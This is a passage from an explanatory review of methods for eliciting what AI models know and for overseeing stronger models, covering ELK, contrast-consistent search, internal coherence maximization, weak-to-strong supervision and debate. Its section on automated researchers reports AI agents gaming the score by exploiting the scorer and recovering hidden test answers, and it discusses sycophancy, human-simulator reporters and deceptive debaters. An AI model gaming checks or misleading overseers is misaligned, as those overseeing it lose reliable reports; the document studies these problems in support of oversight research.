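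A more sceptical reply, *ELK shaving*, asks how trusting the reporter's answer differs from trusting the AI not to deceive people in general. The answer deserves extra trust only if someone can show that the training method favours honest reporters. Nobody has shown this for the worst case, so the objection has not been fully answered.

Charlie Steiner raised a different problem in the comments on the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s announcement. What counts as "the same diamond" depends on how people think about objects, and he worried about assuming, until something goes wrong, that people are competent to judge everything of interest. ARC had limited the problem to plain questions with unambiguous answers. Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of the announcement, explained that a thief might use technology no human could follow, but people would still understand that the diamond was gone. A solution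 to a problem so limited would reveal a missing diamond, but it might not settle how far an experiment on a small model applies to a large one, which is the kind of question that worries Bowkis and colleagues most.

There is also no formal definition of what a model "knows". Christiano and colleagues rely on signs of knowledge, such as a feature of the model's computation that tracks a fact and helps the model predict better. They argue that this is enough for now, because existing methods fail even in cases where nobody would dispute that the model knew the fact.

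### Four measures of reliability

Calling a method of elicitation "reliable" can mean at least four things:

- **Average accuracy** is the share of answers that are right across the questions people usually ask.
- **Worst-case accuracy** is the share that are right on whichever kind of question the method handles worst.
- **Calibration** is the match between stated confidence and results. If a method is calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.
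- **Warning** is whether wrong answers come with some sign of trouble that the user can see in time, such as low confidence or a different answer when the user asks again. Without one, the error is a silent failure.

Suppose a foraging club photographs 1,000 mushrooms and asks an AI whether each is safe to eat. With one way of asking, the AI gets 990 right but calls all ten death caps in the collection safe, so its accuracy is 99% overall and zero on death caps. If it states 99% confidence every time, it is also perfectly calibrated over the whole collection, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the ten fatal answers from the rest.

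With another way of asking, the AI gets only 900 answers right, but it marks 150 as doubtful, and these include all 100 mistakes. Although its average accuracy is much worse, a forager who throws away the doubtful mushrooms can trust the other 850 answers, so most people would rather use this version to decide which mushrooms to eat.

Average accuracy is especially misleading when dangerous cases are rare. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built a training set of computer commands in which 99% were safe and 1% were malicious. A method that labeled every command safe would be 99% accurate on this set but would catch none of the malicious ones.

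They also tested whether the methods give uncertain judgments when they should. They mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A good method would give confident judgments on the mathematics and uncertain ones on the opinions. They tried methods that used either no correct labels or only labels from easier tasks, and none did this reliably. The model was Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, and it had to answer without reasoning step by step, so the result may not hold for current models. But it shows that a method can do well on standard tests without giving a usable measure of confidence, because those tests usually contain only questions that have a correct answer.

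### The reliance threshold

A person deciding whether to act on an unchecked answer needs the probability *p* that it is right. Honest reporting alone does not guarantee a high *p*, because the model may be honestly mistaken. For a yes-or-no question, let *k* be the probability that the model represents the right answer and *r* the probability that the method gets it to report what it represents. If the two are independent,

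*p* = *kr* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *r*).

The second term covers the odd case in which a model misreports a mistaken belief and so happens to be right. With *k* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.9, *p* is 0.86. Perfect elicitation would raise *p* only to 0.95.

Now suppose that acting on a right answer gains *B*, acting on a wrong one loses *L*, and doing nothing gains and loses nothing. The expected result of acting is

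*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is positive when *p*(*B* + *L*) is greater than *L*, so acting is worthwhile when

*p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the reliance threshold. If a courier asks an AI which of two routes is faster, a right answer might save him 20 minutes and a wrong one might lose him 20. Here *L* = *B*, and the threshold is 50%. If a homeowner asks whether her old wiring can take a new oven, a right answer might save her a $100 visit from an electrician and a wrong one might cause $9,900 of fire damage. Here *L* = 99*B*, and the threshold is 99%. An AI that is right 95% of the time would save the courier an average of 18 minutes per question, but the homeowner would lose an average of $400 each time she relied on it.

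Doing nothing often leads to a loss too. If that loss is *D*, the threshold falls to (*L* − *D*) / (*B* + *L*), which is 49% when *L* = 99*B* and *D* = 50*B*. This is why a doctor might reasonably try an uncertain treatment on a patient who is getting worse, but not on one who is stable.

The same quantities determine how much a check is worth. A perfect check prevents the loss from wrong answers, which averages (1 − *p*)*L* per answer. If the AI is right about wiring 99.5% of the time, its accuracy is above the homeowner's threshold, and she should pay for a perfect check only if it costs less than $49.50.

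Calibration matters because *p* differs from one answer to the next. If a method is calibrated, a user can act only on the answers whose stated confidence is above the threshold. Without calibration, the user knows only the average *p* and has to accept or reject all the answers together.

### When errors come together

The threshold above is for a single decision. For many decisions, it also matters whether the errors are independent. Copies of the same model, asked in the same way, are likely to make the same errors. The human simulator is an extreme example, since it gives the wrong answer in every situation that would fool a person.

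If losses simply add up, correlation between errors changes how much the total loss varies but not its average. This variation affects the threshold when many simultaneous errors do more damage than the same number spread out over time.

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI to choose the safety settings at 100 substations. Each right setting saves $10,000 and each wrong one costs $10,000, so the threshold for one substation is 50%. If all 100 are wrong at once, the whole region loses power, which costs another $98 million.

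If the errors are independent and *p* is 0.6, about 40 settings will be wrong, and the company gains $200,000 on average. The chance that all 100 are wrong is 0.4 to the power of 100, so the company can ignore the risk of a blackout. But if every setting depends on the same assumption about the grid, either all 100 are right or all 100 are wrong. The company then has a 60% chance of gaining $1 million and a 40% chance of losing $99 million, an average loss of $39 million. Its threshold is now 99 / (1 + 99), or 99%, even though each setting still has a 60% chance of being right.

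Correlation between errors can also help. If a rocket needs all 100 of its valve settings to be right and each has a 99% chance, independent errors leave a 37% chance of a successful launch. If the settings are all right or all wrong together, the chance is 99%.

Shared errors weaken two common precautions. The first is asking several copies of a model and taking the majority answer. If three copies are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 97% of the time, but if they share all their errors, it is right only 90% of the time. The second is testing a method on a sample first. When the errors in *n* answers have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, the sample is about as informative as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent answers. With *ρ* = 0.1, 300 test answers are about as informative as ten independent ones.

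How reliable elicitation must be therefore depends on its use. A method that is right 95% of the time is reliable enough for the courier but not for the homeowner, and the electricity company can't decide until it knows whether the errors will occur together. A forecast that elicitation will be reliable enough by 2030 has to specify the use, including how much harm a wrong answer would do and how many decisions will depend on the same model.

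## Experiments in eliciting answers without reliable labels

Researchers can measure the reliability of an elicitation method only on questions whose answers they know, so in most experiments they use stand-in tasks. They hide the correct answers while they train or question the model, then use them to score it.

Methods differ in what they use instead of reliable labels. Suppose a museum has 5,000 unsigned drawings and wants a model to pick out the Rembrandts. With unsupervised elicitation, the museum gives the model the drawings and no labels. With easy-to-hard generalization, it adds labels for a few dozen drawings with well-documented histories and hopes that the model will judge the rest by the same standard. With weak-to-strong supervision, it trains the model on labels from a trainee who makes some mistakes. In experiments, these labels usually come from a weaker model. All three methods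 assume that the model already knows a lot about Rembrandt, and they can fail if the model sorts the drawings by something other than the artist, such as the age of the paper.

### Contrast-consistent search

A statement and its negation cannot both be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used this fact to look for a model's knowledge without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

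1. Write out a yes-or-no question with each answer: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Give both texts to the model and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the final word no longer separates the two groups.
4. Train a linear probe to turn the activations for each text into a probability that the text is true.

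Let *p*⁺ be the probability for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ the probability for the "No" text. Training looks for the probe that minimises the average, over all questions, of

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

Neither term of the loss depends on the correct answer. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to every text, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 for one that gives 0.5 to both texts and 1.45 for one that gives 0.9 to both.

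Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with the cut-off set to split their answers evenly between the two options, gave 67.2%. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS's improvement over asking directly was about a quarter of the probe's.

CCS had a larger advantage over the model's own answers when the prompt was misleading. When Burns and colleagues began each prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the probe recovered more accurate answers than the model gave. The misleading questions had little effect on most of the other models, so this evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

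The loss sorts the questions into two groups but does not determine which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues scored both possible assignments and reported the better score, which requires knowing the correct answers. They suggest a way to identify the "yes" group without those answers, using statements joined by "and", but their reported figures do not depend on it.

### Finding something other than the truth

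Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can satisfy the CCS loss by tracking properties other than truth. For any property that divides the questions into two groups, such as having an even number of letters, let *h* be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the others. A probe that gives *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* has a loss of zero, because the probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. A low loss is therefore no evidence that the probe has found the truth.

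The proof does not show that training will find such a probe. A linear probe may be unable to read the property from the activations, and training may tend to find truth for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues argue that training tends to find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations, and they ran several experiments to identify that feature.

In one experiment, Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, processed film reviews, and CCS probes were supposed to separate the positive reviews from the negative ones. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. CCS then classified the reviews no better than chance. Many of the probes had instead learned to separate the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed", some of them perfectly.

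Real data rarely contains anything so odd, but it often contains people's opinions. In another experiment, the prompt introduced an expert called Alice and gave her opinion of each review, again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and failed to predict whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may instead have detected only whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice.

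A third experiment avoids that explanation, because Alice never states her opinion of the text in question. The model had to sort short descriptions by topic, and the prompt explained that Alice always misclassifies companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random initialization, reproduced her mistakes about companies while getting most other topics right. Two simpler unsupervised methods were much less affected, so the result depends on the method. Still, the probes that reproduced Alice's mistakes are a small-scale version of the human simulator in the ELK problem.

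Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to have the same difficulty. Representing what many different people believe helps a model predict internet text, and a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore think a model probably contains many truth-like features, including the beliefs of political groups, superstitious people and celebrities. This would weaken one defence of CCS, which is that there are so few of these features that researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. The experiments establish that such features exist, but not how many there are.

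*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes grouping similar pairs of texts by their activations and subtracting the average within each group before training the probe. This should remove differences like the one between "Banana" and "Shed". When Canavan and colleagues tried the method on mathematics problems with somebody's opinion in the prompt, it was not appreciably more accurate than the original procedure.

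### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels that make sense together. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), gives each example a label such as "true" or "false" and then scores the whole set *D*:

*U*(*D*) = *α* × *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*).

*P*(*D*) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. The procedure hides each label in turn, shows the model the rest, and adds up the log probabilities the model gives to the hidden labels. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled "true". The number *α* sets the balance between the two, and the researchers started with 50.

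Suppose there are four examples. If the model gives each hidden label a probability of 0.9, *P*(*D*) is 4 × ln 0.9, or −0.42. If it can only guess, giving each label a probability of 0.5, *P*(*D*) is −2.77. Labels that follow a concept the model understands therefore score higher than labels that follow none. A set in which every label is "true" would also score higher, so the method needs the check for contradictions. Without that check, the search nearly always ended with such a set on one of the tasks.

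A thousand examples have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, far too many to try. The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model predicts from the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by an amount *d*, it keeps the change with probability exp(−*d*/*T*), where *T* starts at 10 and shrinks. The search has a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5 at the start, and about a 2% chance after a thousand steps, so it can move away from bad early labels but later rarely accepts a change that makes the score much worse. The researchers then train the model on the labels it produced.

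They compared the results with those from other labels, using Llama 3.1 models:

| Task | Trained on ICM's labels | Trained on other labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) | 53.0% |
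| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | not reported |

ICM's win over human labels in the third row is less impressive than it looks, because each training label was one person's hurried judgment, while the researchers scored the results against the majority view of four people. The result is useful, but it doesn't show how ICM would compare with careful human labels.

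Guessing an author's sex from a blog post comes closest in the study to a task beyond human ability. Five experienced readers were right about 60% of the time, while the model reached about 80% without correct labels. The researchers could score the guesses because the bloggers had stated their sex. So in at least one case, ICM elicited an ability that people lack.

ICM fails when the concept people want isn't salient to the model. Wen and colleagues imagined a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model to judge which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance, because mentioning the sun isn't part of the model's concept of a good poem. Searching longer for coherent labels would not reveal this reader's preference.

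The researchers also used ICM to train a reward model based on Claude Sonnet 4. With 5,000 unlabelled comparisons, it beat a reward model trained on 512 human-labelled comparisons by 6% on average. When both had 5,000 comparisons, the one trained on human labels did better on average. On two of the hardest test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, but the one trained on 5,000 human labels got 66% right. A reward model based on Claude Opus 4 rated assistants trained with the two kinds of reward model about equal overall. The assistant trained without human labels was better at conversation and safety and worse at mathematics and code.

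Wen and colleagues believe that requiring labels to predict one another meets Farquhar's objection, but it does so only in part. The requirement excludes features that satisfy the rules of logic but are meaningless to the model. It doesn't exclude "agrees with Alice", because a model that has seen a few labels that follow Alice's opinion could easily predict the rest. Whether ICM finds the truth or Alice's opinion still depends on which is more natural to the model in the circumstances.

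### Three harder tests

Canavan and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had used unusually convenient data. In that data, truth was the most prominent feature, about half of the examples were right, and every question had an answer. They built datasets that each lacked one of these properties and tested a range of methods on them.

Some methods used probes, including CCS. For easy-to-hard generalization, Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to the harder tasks. Another method, bootstrapped prompting, has the model label some examples, shows it those labels, has it label the examples again, and repeats. It is related to ICM but takes less compute, and earlier work found that the two produce labels of similar accuracy. Canavan and colleagues did not run ICM.

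#### Features more prominent than truth

Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. In the modified version, the researchers picked one of the solutions at random and added to the prompt that a professor agreed with it. This tests for sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with people's opinions. Most methods were more than 10 percentage points less accurate on the modified version.

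Changing one solution's punctuation moved most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense moved most by less than 2. The researchers think the professor's opinion lowered accuracy more because it is more salient to the model than exclamation marks are. If so, a method's accuracy on clean data is a poor guide to its accuracy on data full of human opinions.

Political statements were harder still. Each had one label for whether it was factually correct and another for whether it came from the left or the right. Every method's labels matched political leaning better than factual correctness when given a prompt about leaning, but nearly every method still sorted the statements by leaning when given a prompt about factual correctness. A newspaper that used one of these methods to check facts would have received a list sorted by party, and without correct labels for comparison,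 it would not have noticed the error.

The result was similar for comments on news sites. The researchers asked the methods to find sexually explicit comments, but most methods produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better. Only bootstrapped prompting avoided this, and it failed on the political statements.

#### Unbalanced training sets

Canavan and colleagues studied rare dangers using sequences of ten computer commands. In the malicious sequences, an AI agent had downloaded and run a dummy malware file while pretending to do an ordinary task. Safe sequences made up 50%, 99% or 100% of the training set, and the methods had to rank safe sequences above malicious ones.

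The researchers scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the training set was 99% or 100% safe, only easy-to-hard generalization scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B. The balance of the training set didn't affect it because it had learned only from the statements about numbers. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.67, whereas CCS could reach 0.75 if the training set was balanced.

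Even a score of 0.87 would leave a security team with a lot to read. Suppose a company logs 10,000 command sequences, 100 of them malicious, and its staff read them from most to least suspicious. On average, 13% of the 9,900 safe sequences, or about 1,300, will come before any given malicious one. At 0.75, about 2,500 will.

The scores may also slightly overstate how well the methods work. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none of the commands in the malicious ones, so a method could have gained some accuracy by recognising the weaker model's style.

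On the mathematics problems, the effect of an unbalanced training set on CCS depended on the direction of the imbalance. CCS did as well or better when every training solution was wrong, which surprised the researchers, and significantly worse when every one was correct.

#### Questions with no decisive answer

To measure overconfidence, Canavan and colleagues used their mixture of school mathematics and political opinions. Each method gives a statement a score, which is high for "true" and low for "false". Good scores for the mathematics would therefore be widely spread, and good scores for the opinions would cluster in the middle. If *G* is the set of mathematics scores and *P* the set of political scores, the researchers measure

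relative confidence = ½Var(*G*) / [½Var(*G*) + ½Var(*P*) + ¼(*μ*<sub>G</sub> − *μ*<sub>P</sub>)²],

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread, and *μ* is the average. If the mathematics scores have a variance of 9, the political scores a variance of 1, and the averages are equal, relative confidence is 4.5/5, or 90%. If the two sets of scores are spread in exactly the same way, it is 50%.

Some methods ranked the mathematics solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. But every method that did without correct labels for the task had a relative confidence below 60%, so it was roughly as confident about politics as about arithmetic. Canavan and colleagues explain why in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal opinions as correct. Some of the unsupervised methods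 learned to tell mathematics from politics, which was the largest difference in the data but was unrelated to truth.

All these experiments were easier than real use in one respect, because the researchers made two choices using correct answers, which nobody would have for a task beyond human ability. They decided which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true" by checking which gave better results. They also chose which layer of the model to read by seeing where CCS did best on the original mathematics problems.

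### Two attempted remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of different methods. Unsupervised elicitation finds features that matter in the hard task, though perhaps the wrong ones, while easy labels can rule out features unrelated to truth. So they trained a probe on the sum of the CCS loss on the hard examples and the ordinary loss on the labelled easy ones.

They also tried adding up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, hoping that at least one had found the truth. One version added each new probe's scores if it agreed with the existing group on more than half of the examples, and subtracted them otherwise. Another gave the most weight to the probes that did best on the easy labelled task.

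Both remedies sometimes helped, but neither worked reliably across the three challenges. A group of probes that captured the largest differences in the activations was the only approach to favour factual correctness over politics in the political statements, but it failed to separate sexually explicit comments from toxic ones. Combining probes by agreement doesn't help if most of them respond to the professor's opinion, because the group will too.

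The authors acknowledge several limits. They did not test methods that fine-tune the whole model or methods that use weak-to-strong supervision, and they did not try correcting an unbalanced training set with rough labels from a simpler method. These approaches might produce better results. But results could also be worse in practice, since a model might deliberately interfere with attempts to elicit its knowledge, which they did not consider, and real tasks may contain problems that none of their datasets do. They also concede that mixing school mathematics with political opinions is unrealistic.

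### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong supervision accepts that labels will contain mistakes. An experiment needs three models:

- The weak supervisor is a small model trained on correct labels. It then labels new examples, with some errors.
- The student is a large model trained on the weak supervisor's labels.
- The ceiling is the same large model trained on correct labels, as an estimate of the best it can do.

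The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A student that copies its supervisor scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

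PGR measures progress towards the ceiling, which may be low. In this example, a student with a PGR of 1 would still get one answer in ten wrong, too many for the homeowner who needs 99% accuracy. PGR is also unstable when the gap between teacher and ceiling is small. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 62%, a change of one percentage point in the student's score moves PGR by 0.5. The ceiling comes from training on correct labels, so nobody can calculate PGR on a task that lacks them.

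Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They hoped that a strong model would already understand the task, so that a teacher's flawed labels would only have to point it towards the right concept. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers and sometimes more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. When the task was to predict which ChatGPT replies people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. This is the most discouraging result, because that task is the closest of the three to how developers train assistants.

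Like the human simulator, a student can learn to reproduce the mistakes in its labels. Burns and colleagues saw early signs of this. When they used correct answers to choose when to stop, PGR on the language tasks was 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training. However, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones did.

They then changed the training to reward the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the teacher's. For the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In some other settings, such as when teacher and student were similar, it had little effect or reduced performance. Rewarding confidence helps if the student's predictions are better than the teacher's, but a developer without correct labels may not know whether they are.

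*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a mathematical analysis, reaches compatible conclusions. It derives limits on the student's error that depend on the teacher's accuracy and calibration, and it warns against training the student too long on the teacher's labels.

Forecasts depend most on how results change as the gap between teacher and student grows, and the evidence on this is mixed. In the 2023 experiments, larger students recovered more of the performance gap on language tasks and less of it in chess. In *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), which used image recognition, PGR fell steadily as the gap between teacher and student widened. A forecast that extends the trend from one kind of task could therefore be wrong even about whether results will improve or get worse.

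One way to divide a large gap in ability into smaller ones is to use each model to train a slightly stronger one. Burns and colleagues found that this improved results in chess, where large gaps had been the problem, but helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in predicting people's preferences.

### AI agents work on the problem

In April 2026 Anthropic reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) that AI agents had almost closed the gap on one task. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student, a Qwen model with 4 billion, had to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

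The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They made much faster progress when each started with a different vague hint, because without hints they soon converged on the same few ideas.

One of their best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, trained a contrast-consistent search (CCS) probe on the student's activations and compared the probe's answers with the teacher's labels. Training then gave heavy weight to examples where the two agreed and little weight to the rest. The method also used the teacher's labels to decide which end of the probe's scale meant "true", whereas Burns and colleagues had used correct answers for this in 2022. A flawed teacher may therefore be enough to fix this weakness of CCS, provided that the teacher is right more often than not.

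#### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On the mathematics and coding tasks, some worked out the answers from patterns in the data or by other methods that used neither the teacher nor the student's knowledge. Others used their unlimited access to the scoring system to pick runs that had scored well by chance or to recover some of the hidden test answers. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they patched the system, the agents found new tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which summarizes the study, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

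Even with the cheating entries removed, the PGR of 0.97 is probably somewhat higher than the method would achieve on new data of the same kind. If agents can score hundreds of honest attempts on the same test questions, part of the winning score is probably due to luck with those questions.

#### Transfer to other tasks and to production

The researchers took two of the agents' methods from the chat task and applied them to judging mathematics and code. They could adjust the settings but not the methods themselves. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human result. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. Wen and colleagues think this happened because it relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

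They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production infrastructure, using real comparisons of how helpful different replies were. The improvement was 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic's summary and the technical report differ on which method this was. The summary calls it the agents' most effective method, while the report identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78 on the original task.

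That method estimates which of the teacher's labels are wrong by comparing them with the student's preferences. In the production trial, the researchers asked Claude's base model to choose between reply A and reply B with a single token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. Its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues do not think this failure reflects a fundamental limit. They suspect that they failed to elicit what the model knew, since they never let it reason before choosing. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of the data and models the agents used to develop them.

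If the way of asking was at fault, a better prompt might recover much of the gain in the next attempt. But if the method depended on peculiarities of small Qwen models, better prompts would help little, and developers would have to search again for each new model. One trial of one method cannot show which explanation is right. Anthropic has published the code and datasets, so outside researchers can repeat the experiments on the small models, but only Anthropic can repeat the trial on its production infrastructure.

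## Checking with AI assistance as the capability gap grows

When people can't check a model's answer alone, another model can help them. In scalable oversight, a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model, supervises a more capable system, usually with AI help. Forecasting how hard checking will be requires forecasting how good these assisted judges will be and whether the help will keep pace with the systems they supervise.

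### Critiques

The simplest form of help is a critique, in which a model points out faults in an answer and the judge only has to confirm them, as with the software bug in Leike's example. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a tool for people who review requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate with the tool than without it.

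*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes invented problems. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own work was also harder to criticise. Whether critiques keep helping depends on which of these effects grows faster, and this could differ between, say, code and legal advice.

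### Why debate should favour the truth

A judge who hears only from a critic may reject good work because the critic invented a fault. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a debate format in which the other side can respond. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. The proposal assumes that it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one. If so, honest debaters will usually win, and training will make models more honest.

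*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One model submits a large change to a program, and its opponent claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the calculation step by step. The opponent disputes one step, which uses code from a shared library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company has a different version installed. The judge can now settle the dispute by looking up the version, without reading the program.

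Narrowing the dispute this way saves a lot of work. If each round splits a calculation in half and the opponent picks the half that contains the error, 20 rounds are enough to narrow a million steps to one. Irving and his coauthors proved that a judge with little computing power could use such debates to decide problems far too hard for the judge alone. However, they assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power.

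### Arguments too tangled to fault

Real debaters have limited abilities, and a dishonest debater can exploit her opponent's limits. For example, nobody can find the two prime factors of some 600-digit numbers, even though a fast test shows that these numbers have factors. Suppose a debater claims that one of these numbers is prime. She divides the possible factors into four ranges and claims that no range contains one. Her opponent knows that at least one of these four claims is false, but he can't tell which. If he challenges a range that contains no factor, she divides it again, and the debate ends on a small claim that is true, so the judge rules for her.

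The judge could run the fast test here, but most arguments have no such shortcut. An opponent might be confident that a long argument for a model's safety reaches the wrong conclusion, yet be unable to say which of its thousand steps is mistaken. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 and which arose unplanned in experiments.

One solution is to make the debater write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. For a program, that would mean documenting how and why every part works. The honest side can then win without doing an impossible calculation, but narrowing the dispute saves the debaters far less work.

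### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different solution, in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. They call the debaters Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator:

1. Alice gives her answer to a question, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice divides the argument into parts, and Bob estimates the probability that each part is true.
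3. Alice picks one part and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that part until it is small enough for a person to judge.

If Alice correctly says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, she earns more the further it is from the outcome. If she is wrong, she loses by the same amount. In the last round, the outcome is the person's judgment. In earlier rounds, it comes from Bob's estimates for the smaller parts, so he loses if they contradict one another.

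When Alice claims that the 600-digit number is prime, Bob can answer that this is almost certainly false, but that each of the four ranges has a 75% chance of containing no factor. These estimates are consistent if exactly one range contains a factor. Whichever range Alice picks, Bob's estimate is probably off by only 0.25, and if she divides that range into four again, by about 0.06. She can't earn much from these errors, because she doesn't know where the factor is either. If the number were prime and Alice could prove that each range contained no factor, she could show that Bob's doubts were errors and profit from them.

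The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by doubting many parts slightly. The method therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most *ρε*. Suppose a drug worked in two-thirds of its studies. Overturning the majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so *ρ* = 4. For a proof with 1,000 steps that all have to be right, *ρ* is 1,000. An honest Alice who can't find a stable argument loses, so the method rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones.

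The guarantees are also weak in practical terms. After *d* rounds, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup>, which is about 0.0002 for *ρ* = 4 and five rounds. Bob's estimates must be precise enough to detect such a small difference. The upper bound on the computing he needs grows as 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of parts in each round, so the factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

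An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the theorem wrong, and three of its authors later found and fixed the error. The corrected version still relies on people judging the final small claims well. Voudouris and colleagues (2026) found in theoretical work that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors.

### People who talk to a model

The first experiments with human judges used a simpler setup than debate. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable at the task than the participants but less capable than the experts who wrote the answer key. Participants answered specialised exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to read. They could chat as much as they liked with the model,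 which served as an unreliable assistant. With its help they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

Only five people worked on each task, and Bowman and colleagues excluded the best performer on each because that person already outscored the model without help. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) later reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to get an exam question right if they had sent the assistant more than one message. The researchers suspect that people often gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the assistant's. This strategy scores higher than either the person or the assistant alone, but it stops helping once the person has no correct answers to add to the model's.

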